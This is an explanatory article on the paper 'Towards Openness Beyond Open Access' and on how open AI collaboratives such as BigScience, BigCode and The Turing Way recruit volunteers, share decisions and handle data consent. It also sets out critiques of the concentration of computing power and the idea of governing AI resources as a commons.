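# "Towards Openness Beyond Open Access": participation and governance in open AI projects

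## The paper and the three communities it studied

*Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023) is a short paper by Jennifer Ding, Christopher Akiki, Yacine Jernite, Anne Lee Steele and Temi Popo about how people outside the large technology companies develop artificial intelligence together. It covers three "open AI collaboratives", the authors' name for distributed, largely volunteer communities that build AI models, tools or working practices and invite outsiders to take part. (They are unrelated to the company OpenAI.) The BigScience Workshop built a language model, The Turing Way writes a handbook on doing data research well, and the Mozilla Festival's Building Trustworthy AI Working Group gathers people around many small projects. The authors follow a newcomer's path through each community and argue that openness in AI should cover more than the right to download the results.

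### What "open" usually means

In most discussions of AI, a project is open if outsiders can get what it produced. This includes the training data, the code, the documentation and the weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. A developer can release all, some or none of these artefacts. An "open-weight" model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the data and training code are public.

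In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, tried to settle what "open source" means for AI with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Under it, an AI system is open source if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. To allow this, the developer must supply the parameters (including the weights) and the complete source code for training and running the system. The developer does not have to supply the training data, but must provide "data information", a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

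Critics attacked that last allowance at once. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025), an article on the definition's first anniversary, lists it first among the complaints, before doubts that "open source" can apply to AI at all and the fear that stretching the term would make it useless. The argument continues. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salon* (2026), a day of discussions on 21 October in Raleigh, North Carolina, covered the definition's impact and practical use. In November the Initiative described the event as the first of a series on the definition's future.

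European law makes a similar distinction. Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, and its second paragraph exempts open-source releases from two of them: keeping technical documentation ready for the authorities, and informing the firms that build the model into their own products. In the European Commission's *Article 53*, the consolidated text as at 27 July 2026, the exemption has two conditions. The licence must allow access, usage, modification and distribution, and the provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models with "systemic risks", the Act's category for the most powerful ones, are not exempt.

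Both tests assess only what is released at the end. A company could build a model in complete secrecy, publish everything on the Initiative's list the day it finished, and pass. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, note that the definition does not require collaborative development. This is a little odd, since more than 100 people from 27 countries helped draft the definition, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025).

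Openness of access is the degree to which outsiders can obtain a project's artefacts. Openness of process is the degree to which they can watch, join and influence the work while it is going on. A project can have plenty of one and little of the other. BLOOM, the model that came out of BigScience, has an OpenRAIL licence, which lets people use and share the model freely but forbids a list of harmful uses. It therefore fails the Initiative's test, which requires freedom of use for any purpose. Yet BigScience gave more than a thousand volunteers the chance to shape the model, while the secretive company in the example above gave nobody that chance.

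### A workshop on access to collaboration

The authors presented the paper in December 2022 at *Broadening Research Collaborations in ML*, a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and posted it online the following month. The workshop's organisers criticised the usual way of democratising research. They wrote that course materials, papers and code had become easy to get, but that people also learn research by doing it with others, and "scaling people and research groups is much harder than scaling websites". They asked whether "access to collaboration itself" could become more open, and named BigScience among the projects that blur the old boundaries between universities, companies and community groups.

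Ding and her co-authors answer by describing communities that already try this. They map each community as a user journey, a service-design method that traces the stages a person goes through in using a service. The stages here are discovering a community, joining it, contributing and leading. According to its abstract, *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* is meant to explain how and why such communities work and what "additionality" they bring, meaning what would not exist without them.

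### BigScience, The Turing Way and the Mozilla group

BigScience is the only one of the three that set out to train a large model. According to the paper, it ran from May 2021 to July 2022 and had over 1,000 volunteers. A longer case study that Jernite also co-wrote, *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), traces the project to talks in late 2020 and early 2021. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was discussing the French public supercomputer Jean Zay with people from the two bodies that built and ran it. The machine had nearly 2,700 graphics processors, and the talks soon turned to a language model with about 100 billion parameters. Companies were training most models of that size in private, without oversight from other researchers or the people the models might harm. The request for computing time listed openness, inclusion and responsibility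 as the project's values.

The participants divided the work among working groups, each of which took on one topic, such as data governance, evaluation or engineering. Ten proposed groups grew to thirty. Together they produced ROOTS, a multilingual dataset of 1.6 terabytes, and trained BLOOM on it. They also wrote an ethical charter and BLOOM's licence, and thirty legal scholars spent a week studying the international law that applied to the technology. When Akiki and colleagues mapped where participants lived, they plotted 308 people in 38 countries, each with at least one contribution that the project could trace. The figure of 1,000 presumably includes people who signed up but did little, or whose work could not be traced.

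The Turing Way is a free online handbook on reproducible, ethical and collaborative data science, and it does not make models. By the time of the paper, more than 400 people had helped write it since 2019. According to Jisc's *The Turing Way forward*, it began as a guide to reproducibility, which means doing research so that others can repeat it. Kirstie Whitaker of The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed it, and a small team of software engineers, data librarians and research fellows began the work. A second round of funding in 2019 widened the scope to include how researchers collaborate and communicate. The handbook later passed 300 chapters, and more than 1,000 people joined the community's platforms, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *The Turing Way Handbook*.

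The Turing Way's later history bears on whether such a community can survive without its host, which the paper could not have answered in 2022. The Turing Way was an initiative of the Institute until May 2025, according to Teesside University's *The Turing Way Practitioners Hub Expert in Residence*, and has since told its contributors that it is no longer affiliated. It has continued to operate, and for 2025 The Turing Way (2026) counted 18 "Collaboration Cafés", its regular online meetings, and six to eight active working groups. These figures are a sign that the community is still active, but not that it is growing, and the separation is still recent.

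The Building Trustworthy AI Working Group belongs to the Mozilla Festival, an event run by the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Since 2020 it had gathered over 400 members and finished more than 20 projects. The paper classes it as work on "ecosystems" because it mainly gives people a place to find collaborators and complete a project, rather than a single model or book to build together. This makes it the hardest of the three to judge by output, since a reader cannot tell from the number of projects whether they were useful tools or prototypes that nobody opened again.

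The three communities define "open" differently. Ding's slide deck, which shares the title of the paper *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, pairs each community with a quotation. For BigScience, openness means that people understand what the researchers are talking about and can "try it themselves". For The Turing Way, "Open Science is a buffet", which suggests that people take the practices they can use and leave the rest. The Mozilla group's version is "accessible and transparent to all, and with ownership shared by all". Only the Mozilla version includes ownership, which makes it much more demanding than the other two. A company that put a well-documented model on a public website would meet BigScience's description without sharing control of anything.

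### What the paper claims, and what Ding argued later

"Towards Openness Beyond Open Access" makes a modest central claim, calling for a "broader practice" of openness in which inviting people into the work counts alongside publishing the results. It does not discuss whether developers should release weights, how people might misuse a model, or how anyone should decide what to release. It takes no side in the dispute over publishing or withholding AI work, although readers who know that dispute could easily misread "beyond open access" as a ranking. Someone could accept everything in the paper and still think that BigScience should have kept BLOOM's weights private, or that every company should publish its own.

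Ding drew a sharper contrast between artefacts and process the next year, in talks and essays. In the slides for a June keynote, *What Defines the “Open” in “Open AI”?*, Ding (2023) wanted "open" to mean more than code on GitHub, the site where programmers share their work, and more than "anyone can use it", a phrase Ding followed with making money from it and harming people with it. On another slide, Ding argued against relying on access alone because the average person cannot do much with a downloadable dataset or model.

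Two essays by Ding followed in July, both titled *Building Better AI in the Open*. In the one published with LOTI, a body that works on technology for London's local governments, Ding asks whether a model counts as open because people can obtain its data, weights and outputs, or because of how its makers run "the process of production and governance". This is the clearest statement of the distinction. The other essay is a chapter in *State of Open* (2023), a report from OpenUK, which promotes open technology in Britain. The distinction is less clear there because Ding (2023) treats code as part of the process, although people can download code just as they can download weights.

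The OpenUK essay makes the fuller case, claiming four benefits for open AI: faster innovation and better performance, fairer ways of handling data, public trust through open standards, and a wider say in what counts as a "better" model. The evidence for the first has little to do with participation. Ding cites Stable Diffusion and Falcon, two models that outsiders could download, and the burst of development that followed the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, when outsiders gained access without being invited to take part. BigScience is much better evidence for the second benefit, because its organisers documented their progress in public and let outsiders join the work on licensing and data governance. Even so, Ding suggests only that this kind of data governance might spare a project costly lawsuits. The arguments for the third and fourth benefits, about what standards and wider participation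 should achieve, may well be right, but Ding gives no measurements to support them.

Ding also concedes that there are "valid concerns" about the harm unrestricted openness can do, a point the 2022 paper leaves out. The essay moves on to the benefits without working through those concerns, but it later presents OpenRAIL licences as a way to keep a model accessible while forbidding harmful uses. So Ding's later position is not that more openness is always better. The chapter was also meant to contribute to the Open Source Initiative's search for a definition, and it proposed one based on safe, ethical, responsible and inclusive practices. Version 1.0 of the Initiative's definition, fifteen months later, instead has requirements for data information, code and parameters, and none for who takes part.

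In November 2024, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) took a more sceptical view of the whole vocabulary of openness in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They argue that claims about open AI are often imprecise and draw attention away from how few companies dominate large-scale development. Their argument casts doubt on Ding's hope that openness can correct an imbalance of power. BigScience illustrates the difficulty, since its volunteers could join and influence the work but needed a national supercomputer to do it, and they held most of their discussions on a company's chat system.

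### How much the method can show

Ding and her co-authors worked from public documents and interviews with community leaders. They do not say how many interviews they conducted. They did not interview ordinary members or people who had left, and they did not measure outcomes.

They also had inside knowledge of the communities they wrote about. Akiki and Jernite had worked on BigScience, and Jernite was employed by Hugging Face. Ding worked at The Alan Turing Institute, which then hosted The Turing Way. Steele worked with The Turing Way's community, and a colleague calls her "a skilful interviewer and ethnographer" in a briefing from The Alan Turing Institute (2023). Popo came from Mozilla, and the paper uses a member's "our" in explaining that the Mozilla group did something "to expand our reach".

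None of this makes the descriptions wrong. Insiders know which channels people really use, and readers can check much of what they report against public handbooks and repositories. Documents and accounts from a few leaders are good enough evidence that communities like these exist and have deliberate routes from newcomer to leader. They are weaker evidence of how well those routes work, because leaders are by definition the people for whom they worked. Someone who joined a chat channel, could not follow the discussion and left after two weeks would describe the same community differently, and there may be many more such people than leaders.

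The promise to show "additionality" is the hardest to keep. To know what BigScience added, readers would want a comparison, perhaps with a similar model from a closed team, or at least an example of a decision about BLOOM that went differently because outsiders took part. Profiles of three communities that had all produced something by 2022 cannot provide that evidence, and this choice of cases excludes any collaborative that fell apart early.

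The paper has had a modest reception. Paris and colleagues cite it twice in their study of what openness in AI can mean. They treat sorting systems into "open" and "closed" as one of the problems with applying "openness", a term borrowed from software, to AI.

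## How people join, contribute and come to lead

*Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* has no figures for how many people who discover a community go on to join it, contribute and lead. BigScience left enough public records to work out some of these figures. The Turing Way and the Mozilla group are harder to check.

### Discovering a community

People mostly heard of the three communities through prominent members and the reputation of the host organisations, according to the community leaders interviewed for the paper. This favours people already in the same professional circles, and each community tried to reach beyond them. The Turing Way looked for open-science organisations around the world to work with. The Mozilla group invited local partners in the cities that hosted the festival.

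BigScience's recruiting is the best documented. Its organisers sent 200 to 300 targeted invitations before an open call brought in around 1,000 people, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with developers. They approached grassroots groups, national libraries and universities, and explained where each person's expertise might fit. Akiki and colleagues report that most of the people they contacted this way agreed to a video call.

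BigScience also held online hackathons between October and December 2021, which *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (2022) describes. The one on African languages was a joint event with Masakhane, a grassroots community for African language technology, and other partners helped with Asian languages and Latin American Spanish. In sessions of one to six hours, participants filled in a form for each source of language data they knew of, while a BigScience member answered questions. The form required a name and an email address, but the organisers left out demographic questions to make it easier to take part.

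Some people don't join because they never see an announcement, and nobody can count them. BigScience advertised the hackathons on social media, mainly through its own and its partners' Twitter accounts, so it probably missed many people who didn't follow any of those accounts.

### Joining, and watching without joining

A person needs years of qualifications and must pass interviews to join an AI research lab. Ding and her co-authors contrast this with the "digital doorways" of the three collaboratives, such as a mailing list, a chat workspace or a video call. They write that each community is open to any interested participant.

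BigScience's written rules limited who could join. BigScience's *How to join* told people to request entry through a form. It described the workshop as open to researchers, meaning people at a research organisation whose job included publishing papers, and to people with professional expertise relevant to the project's social aspects. It offered everyone else a mailing list about public events and said the workshop was "NOT a good place to learn about AI or find mentors". Those who got in also signed a code of conduct, according to BigScience's *Participants*. The entry rules excluded students and hobbyists, though it is unclear how strictly the organisers applied them. Joining was still far easier than joining a lab.

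In BigScience's early days, anyone on the internet could read the project's shared documents and discussion forum, but only participants could write in them, according to its *General introduction to the tools*. The documents stayed readable by default, but the discussion mostly ended up on Hugging Face's company Slack, where participants were guests who could see the channels of the working groups they had joined. An outsider could therefore read a plan for governing the data but not most of the discussion behind it.

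Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) point out in *EleutherAI* that this Slack was invite-only and closed to non-participants. They belong to EleutherAI, a volunteer group that works mostly on a public chat server, and were defending its claim to be the only major lab that does so. This gave them a reason to stress the difference, but Akiki and colleagues describe the Slack in much the same way.

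Many people who join only read. Community leaders said this "lurking" is common and that nobody should look down on it, since it gives newcomers a safe way to learn how a community works before they contribute. BigScience built lurking into its roles. Its *Working Groups* document made everyone who joined an "advisor" by default, and an advisor had only to read a newsletter every two weeks and offer feedback. The leaders' tolerance seems sensible, but lurking makes a community harder to judge, because a contented lurker and a person who has given up look the same in the records.

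### Making a first contribution

When a newcomer can start depends on the work. The Turing Way is writing a handbook, so a new member can add or correct a page at any time. Each year, the Mozilla group's leaders select projects. The teams start in the autumn and finish in time for the spring festival, so someone who arrives in February finds the projects well under way.

BigScience had the least room for latecomers, because the supercomputer's availability set a deadline for the training data. Ideally, participants would have decided how to govern the data, then found sources, then prepared and analysed the text, but they had to do much of this in parallel. Anyone who wanted a say in the dataset's contents presumably had little influence once training began. Before then, joining a working group was simple. Members with some time and some interest or expertise could ask to join any group,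 according to BigScience's *Organisation*, by adding their names to a shared document.

The difficulty in contributing to The Turing Way is technical. Contributors submit text through GitHub, which programmers use daily but many other researchers have never used, so newcomers often make their first contribution alongside an experienced member who explains each step. Even people with technical training may need such help. In *Enjoying the Product but Not Joining the Builders* (2026), a survey of computing students about open-source software, one contributor recalled starting on GitHub "with practically no knowledge of Git", its underlying version-control tool. The 107 students who had never contributed reported being more limited by skill and time than the 15 who had. The group of contributors is small, and software projects differ from AI collaboratives. But if computing students find the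 tools hard, a librarian or a lawyer is unlikely to find them easier. An experienced member can help newcomers with the skills, but not with a lack of time.

BigScience offered less of this support. It had no internal mentoring programme, although working-group chairs had to maintain introductory material and someone was available to help at the hackathons. "A novice working beside an experienced member" describes The Turing Way much better than BigScience.

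People also leave after they start contributing. Phang and colleagues found that EleutherAI's volunteers sometimes lost interest gradually, or delivered work late or not at all. Masakhane told Linåker and colleagues that volunteers leave when their jobs or lives change, so it decided to hire a community manager.

### Coming to lead

Members of the three communities may become leaders because an existing leader invites them, or because they take responsibility for an important piece of work and gradually become the person everyone consults about it. Any member can also lead by proposing a project and recruiting people for it. The interviewed leaders also remembered small beginnings, such as a member being asked for an opinion in a meeting. Such encouragement matters in groups where many people do not think of themselves as technical. Organizations also hire people to help lead, as Hugging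 Face did for BigScience and The Alan Turing Institute did for The Turing Way.

BigScience's chairs were volunteers who put their own names forward in the shared document, and the existing chairs had a say on additions. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face or the other organisers could ask a candidate to withdraw, or a chair to step down, if they were not putting in enough work. The rules included an advance apology for "a certain degree of arbitrariness". A chair coordinated the group, summarised its work for everyone else and kept discussion respectful. If no one else was active, the chair also had to produce a bare-bones version of the group's task. That requirement would have put off many people with full-time jobs elsewhere.

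Much of a leader's work is "glue work", the coordination that holds a project together. This includes scheduling calls across time zones, telling one group what another has decided, chasing late tasks and helping newcomers find their place. *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* counts programme and community management as leadership for this reason. At BigScience, two Hugging Face employees did this work as technical programme managers, one full-time and one part-time. Akiki and colleagues write that planning would have been even harder without them, and strongly recommend that future projects dedicate significant resources to such roles early on. Volunteers could lead a working group, but the project also depended on paid staff who could work on it during office hours.

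### How many people got that far

Over 1,200 people registered with BigScience and received access to its channels. Akiki and colleagues traced a direct contribution to the released artefacts for 365 of them, or about 30%. The other 70% were not all dropouts, since the default role asked only for reading and occasional advice, and a useful comment in a meeting would leave no trace in the dataset or the code. The count also has no minimum size of contribution, so the 365 could include people who did one brief task as well as people who spent a year on engineering.

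Linåker and colleagues report that SpeakLeash, a Polish community that builds language models, has about 100 active members and over 3,500 passive ones on its chat server. Under 3% are active, about a tenth of the share at BigScience. Most of that gap may come from how the two communities count. Joining a chat server usually takes a click, whereas BigScience asked for a form and a relevant background, and its 365 contributors include everyone who contributed at any time. SpeakLeash's community has still contributed a good deal, including more than 60,000 responses to surveys on toxic language. But an internal team does most of the model training, because few people in Poland have the expertise, and one member of the project thought that involving 300 people in it would be very inefficient. Both communities have far more members than active contributors. That is no failing in a volunteer project,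 but it makes membership a poor measure of how many people shaped a model.

Only 24 participants, 2% of those who registered, answered BigScience's closing survey. They rated the project very highly, almost 70% said they would join a follow-up, and none said they would refuse. These results are weak evidence of what participants in general thought, especially those who stopped taking part, because so few people answered and those who fill in a questionnaire at the end of a long project are likely to be the ones who enjoyed it.

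The complaints deserve more attention because they came from people who were probably well disposed towards the project. Respondents rated communication between working groups much lower than communication within them. The Slack setup may have contributed, because it gave people access to their own groups' channels, although chairs met every two weeks to keep the groups in touch. Respondents also found it hard to orient themselves if they joined late, because there were so many channels and groups, which had developed without a plan. Some criticised the dominance of English, even though the project's purpose was to build a multilingual model. Twenty-four answers are too few to show how widespread these problems were, but joining late and having weak English are both likely reasons for a newcomer to leave quietly.

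### Unpaid work

Most survey respondents had joined as volunteers, without explicit pay. BigScience was an informal collaboration with no legal entity of its own and had no way to pay contributors or cover expenses other than computing.

One objection is that "participation" in such a project is a flattering name for free labour. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this danger "participation-washing". They distinguish three kinds of participation: work, which improves a system and often goes unacknowledged; consultation, in which designers ask people for their views over a short period; and justice, a long-term partnership that benefits both sides. Where participation is work, they want people to be able to consent and to opt out, and to be offered compensation.

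The people in Sloane and colleagues' examples of work mostly never chose to build AI, such as web users who label pictures to prove they are human. BigScience's volunteers applied to join, knew what they were making and could leave, so the project met the first two conditions. It did not meet the third, and a company gained from the work. Someone from BigScience told Linåker and colleagues that the project's lessons shaped Hugging Face's platform and software libraries. The hackathons are closer to what Sloane and colleagues criticise, because they collected local knowledge in a few hours from people who might have no further part in the project. Aware of this risk, the organisers invited participants to list any language resources useful for their own work, including ones that BLOOM could not use, so that the catalogue would have some value beyond the model.

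Volunteers are usually said to get something other than money. The leaders of the three communities said that members want to work on problems they can't work on in their jobs, gain experience in AI and produce a paper or a tool. Akiki and colleagues add visibility, contacts and job prospects. Some BigScience contributors later took its code and techniques to AI companies such as Mistral and Cohere, though they might have found those jobs anyway.

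Authorship is the most concrete of these rewards, and BigScience was generous with it. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists hundreds of people by the kind of work they did. "Major Contributors" includes anyone who spent more than 20% of their time on the project, and "Organization" credits the project's coordinators, whose work often earns no authorship. The project also led to at least 16 other papers.

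This is a good answer to the objection for a salaried researcher, because publications count towards the next post or grant and the employer may in effect be paying for the hours. It is a weaker answer for a freelance translator or a community organiser, who can do little with a place on a list of several hundred authors. The promise of skills also doesn't apply equally to everyone. Many survey respondents had joined to learn, but BigScience had told beginners to look elsewhere, so the learning was mainly for people who already knew a fair amount.

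The reply therefore rebuts the charge that BigScience exploited most of its volunteers, but it does not address the people who could not afford to volunteer. If they are disproportionately from poorer countries or outside universities, unpaid work keeps out some of the people an open collaborative hopes to bring in. Masakhane's representative advised projects to ask contributors how they want to be recognised or compensated, and to pay them fairly. To pay contributors, BigScience would first have had to become an organisation that could hold money, which its organisers decided would take too long.

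## Who makes the decisions

A volunteer can spend months preparing a dataset without having any say over what goes into it. Leading is the last stage of the user journey in *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, but reaching it doesn't by itself determine how much someone can decide. Documents from BigScience and its successor BigCode, which trained models to write computer code, partly show how much leaders in those projects could decide.

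### Consensus in BigScience

Akiki and colleagues describe BigScience as bottom-up and based on consensus. Before acting on a decision, a group was meant to address every concern from the people the decision directly affected and from those with relevant expertise. Chairs had to alert other groups to decisions that touched their work. The organisers put written discussion first so that people in any time zone could take part, but they found live meetings better for nuanced discussion. Participants could also start working groups on new topics, which increased the number of groups from ten to thirty.

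The ethical charter was the hardest text to write this way. Its drafters alternated between live meetings and written comments, and struggled to involve many people until there was a first draft to discuss. They adopted the latest version through a questionnaire. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire left less room to argue over individual points, but it reached people who had no time for the meetings. That seems a reasonable trade-off, although most of those people were probably responding to a text that a much smaller group had written.

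BigScience was slow to reach consensus, and the supercomputer's schedule was fixed. When the project had to settle something by a certain date, Hugging Face often committed its own resources to meet the deadline. Akiki and colleagues call it "far from certain" that BigScience would have achieved what it did without those resources. The project depended on Hugging Face even more because it had no legal entity. This let people from industry join without formal approval from their managers, but it left the project with no staff or money of its own.

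Linåker and colleagues are blunter, writing that power remained concentrated with Hugging Face, that only the company dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and that its Chief Scientific Officer had the final say. Yet elsewhere in the study they cite BigScience as an example of informal, decentralised governance. Both descriptions could be right if the working groups settled most questions and the company stepped in when they couldn't. Neither account includes a case of the officer overruling a group, so it is hard to tell how much the final say mattered in practice.

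The volunteers' bargaining position was weak in any case. Akiki and colleagues concede that the engineers, some of the modelling groups, and a few people to filter an existing dataset would have been enough to train a multilingual model. The rest were there because the project wanted to be inclusive and responsible. The volunteers needed Hugging Face to produce a model, but if the lawyers and ethicists had walked out, Hugging Face could probably still have produced one, though it would have been less carefully governed.

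Some people thought BigScience relied too much on consensus. A developer from EleutherAI told Linåker and colleagues that the project "was done by committee" and that this took a lot of time and work. EleutherAI's own core team keeps control of its most important software, so the developer had reason to prefer that arrangement. But in BigScience's closing survey, most of the few participants who said what they would change also wanted "a bit more steering", along with more funding and the chance to join earlier.

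### Two companies in charge of BigCode

BigCode had a clearer hierarchy from the start. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) traces the project to a conversation between Harm de Vries of ServiceNow, a business-software company, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. The two companies signed a research agreement that set the project's scope and the terms for involving everyone else, and announced BigCode in September 2022. The card is the project's own account, since Ding and Jernite helped write it and all its contributors except Ding worked for one of the two companies.

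To join, people needed a professional research background and time to commit. By May 2023 there were 675 participants from 62 countries, about a third of them in the United States. The total includes guest experts who joined particular discussions without formally applying.

Participants could join any working group and propose new ones, which the steering committee had to approve. If members could not settle a question, the leader of their working group guided further discussion. If that failed, the steering committee made the decision. The committee was also responsible for research strategy and publication goals. De Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led it, and the six people in the original core team supporting them also came from the two companies.

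Hughes and colleagues call this "open governance", which is accurate if it means that participants could join the discussions. They did not control the outcome. Still, BigCode's rules had one advantage over BigScience's, because a newcomer could find out who would settle disagreements.

The companies paid for most of what the project needed. The first model, SantaCoder, was trained on ServiceNow's computers, and the larger StarCoder on a Hugging Face cluster of 512 graphics processors. The companies' employees contributed the equivalent of six full-time posts. Volunteers put in at least as much time, by Hughes and colleagues' estimate, but had no seat in the original leadership.

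Hugging Face also spent $39,000 on 1,399 crowd workers (about $28 each), who marked names, passwords and other private information in samples of code. The organisers set the hourly rate to match the highest minimum wage of any US state, adjusted for local prices. Unlike the volunteers, these workers had guaranteed fair pay, but BigCode hired them for a task and not to help run the project.

### Whose code could BigCode use?

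BigCode used existing code from GitHub to train a model to write code, so its choice of training data affected many programmers who had never heard of the project. ServiceNow's team began downloading the code months before the public launch, so the basic plan was in place before any volunteer could object.

BigCode looked for repositories (project folders) with an open-source licence, reasoning that people who choose one are usually willing to have their work reused. It excluded licences with an attribution clause, which requires users to credit the author, because a model cannot reliably give credit for what it has learned. Under the dataset's terms of use, people who download it must still obey attribution clauses "when required", which is somewhat inconsistent with that exclusion. Experts in a working group on law, ethics and governance helped plan how to collect and manage the data. BigCode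 released the dataset, The Stack, on 27 October 2022.

Hughes and colleagues accept that a licence is doubtful evidence of consent here, because many programmers chose theirs before models like these existed. On 15 November BigCode introduced "Am I in The Stack", a tool that let developers check whether the dataset included their repositories. If it did, they could request removal in two clicks, and BigCode automatically confirmed that the request came from the owner's GitHub account. Giving the choice to the owner followed GitHub's rules and made requests easy to verify, but it gave no separate say to others who had written code in the repository.

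The opt-out had gaps. The tool appeared almost three weeks after the dataset was made public, and a removal applied only to later versions. BigCode trained StarCoder on version 1.2, which left out the code of everyone who had requested removal by February 2023. Anyone who discovered the tool in April was too late, because BigCode had no reliable way to remove specific material from a trained model. Open-source licences also let people copy code into their own repositories, and an author's request did not reliably remove those copies.

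Only 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared StarCoder's training data. Perhaps few programmers minded, but it is at least as likely that few knew about the opt-out tool. BigCode publicised it on Twitter, but Hughes and colleagues don't estimate how many affected developers saw it, so the number of opt-outs is poor evidence of whether developers consented.

Between January and March 2023, BigCode members also held interviews and workshops with 50 participants, mostly from North America and Europe, including scientists, software engineers and community managers. They recruited through The Alan Turing Institute and The Turing Way and held one workshop at the Mozilla Festival, so two of the three communities in Ding's 2022 paper helped with the consultation. Most participants felt neutral or positive about models learning from their permissively licensed code. They liked the tool and wanted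 to know about the use of their code and have a choice in it, but no interviewee wanted to opt out.

During the first stage of the process, BigCode asked people who opted out for their reasons. Some replied that it should have used an opt-in system, taking code only from people who had agreed beforehand. Others thought it unfair to use their work without paying them, or feared legal liability if someone traced a model's output back to them. A few reasons were unrelated to principle, such as the belief that their code was too poor to be worth learning from.

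Neither group represents programmers in general. The first came largely from networks already interested in open data, and the second consisted of people who had objected. They disagree about whether programmers who don't respond, including those who never hear of the project, should be treated as having agreed. An opt-out in effect does this. An opt-in, which treats them as having refused, would probably have produced a much smaller dataset, since most people don't answer such requests. This may be why BigCode kept the opt-out, but Hughes and colleagues do not explain the choice or say who made it.

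The objections are published, and BigCode simplified the opt-out in March 2023, so participation may well have improved the process. But the consultation began after BigCode had first released the dataset and trained SantaCoder. By then it was too late to ask whether the project should use people's code without their explicit agreement.

### Fourteen projects compared

Linåker and his co-authors, including Ding, looked at whether other projects share power differently. They started from the 250 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that met their criteria. This initial sample had no community-driven projects, so they added some they already knew. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that had released language models, usually for 30 to 60 minutes, and two researchers checked the coding of each transcript. They then sorted the projects into five types.

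| Type of project | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Single company | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company, sometimes with advice from chosen partners |
| Single research institute | AI Singapore's SEA-LION, Ai2's OLMo | The institute, under some influence from partners and funders |
| Several organisations | OpenGPT-X in Germany | The partners, within a formal agreement |
| Grassroots, with a non-profit sponsor | EleutherAI's Pythia, SpeakLeash's Bielik | A core group, while volunteers run many activities themselves |
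| Grassroots, with a company sponsor | BigScience's BLOOM | Working groups, with the company holding the final say |

The boundaries are not firm. Linåker and colleagues put Aya, a multilingual project from the non-profit arm of the company Cohere, under non-profit sponsors in their results and under company sponsors in their discussion. BigCode was not in the study, but it would fit best in the last row.

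Even the grassroots projects centralise some decisions. SpeakLeash's founders make the critical decisions about training its models, while its members build data-collection tools and adapt the models for teaching. EleutherAI's staff control two widely used software libraries because a careless change could break other people's work, which is a good reason for central control and has little to do with protecting a sponsor's interests. Volunteers can still start their own projects and sometimes lead official ones.

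The study's main finding is that broad participation comes after a model is released, when anyone with the skills can test it, adapt it to another language or build an application on it. A Meta employee told the researchers that people had uploaded about 60,000 modified versions of Llama. While a model is in training, developers mostly collaborate with selected partners who bring expertise, data or computing power. The refinement stage before release is mostly internal.

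People who join after a model's release cannot influence earlier decisions about how it was built. Someone who adapts Llama to a new language doesn't need a seat on a committee and can, subject to the licence, take the modified version in a direction Meta never planned. This gives them real independence, but they cannot change Meta's choice of original training data. BigScience was unusual in letting outsiders take part in those earlier decisions.

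The finding that early participation was selective is fairly credible, despite the study's possible biases. Linåker and colleagues chose mostly successful, well-known projects and heard from developers, who may make their own collaboration sound better than it was. They did not set out to interview ordinary contributors or users, and one author worked for Hugging Face, which ran or sponsored two of the projects. These biases would more likely exaggerate early participation than hide it.

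### Computing power, money and hosts

All this supports a stronger objection, that control of computing power and money matters more than who attends the meetings. In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) had already argued that "open" is often more an aspiration or marketing term than a technical description. In their later *Nature* paper, they examine the models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power behind AI systems. They agree that openness can make a system easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but conclude that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power, and that companies often use the language of openness in ways that increase it.

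Participation seems to answer only part of the criticism of openness in AI, which is mainly aimed at openness of access. It offers people a say in a project as well as something to download, but the volunteers in BigScience and BigCode did not control the machines that both projects ran on. An organisation that controls the machines can refuse to start a project or can stop it halfway, and the volunteers cannot overrule it even if they all agree.

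Software gives companies a less visible kind of control. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, as an example of a platform whose owners could shape the field's default designs and working methods. Widder co-wrote the paper, so it does not independently confirm the earlier argument.

A project that does not train models depends less on its host. The Turing Way has carried on since separating from The Alan Turing Institute. A handbook needs editors and somewhere to put the text, and volunteers can provide both, although losing paid coordinators would still make the work harder. The Mozilla group may be harder to separate from its host because its projects follow the festival's calendar. Without the festival, members would lose their deadline and much of their audience.

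### Could the participants run the computers?

One reply to the objection is to put the computing power under shared control. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) bases its case for this on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for studying how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Ostrom found that shared resources can last for centuries without private owners or a state in charge if the community has suitable rules. For example, members need to know who belongs and be able to monitor one another's use, and most people affected by the rules must be able to help change them.

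This last principle separates a commons from a resource that is merely open to everyone, and public computing falls short of it. The planned US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC supercomputers pool public money and make machines available to many researchers, but administrators decide who gets to use them. Garrido-Merchán therefore regards both as only partway to a commons. Possible remedies include an elected board to allocate computing time, a council of the institutions that use the machines, or online voting through a decentralised organisation. Garrido-Merchán warns that wealthy members could dominate such an organisation if votes depend on how many digital tokens a person holds.

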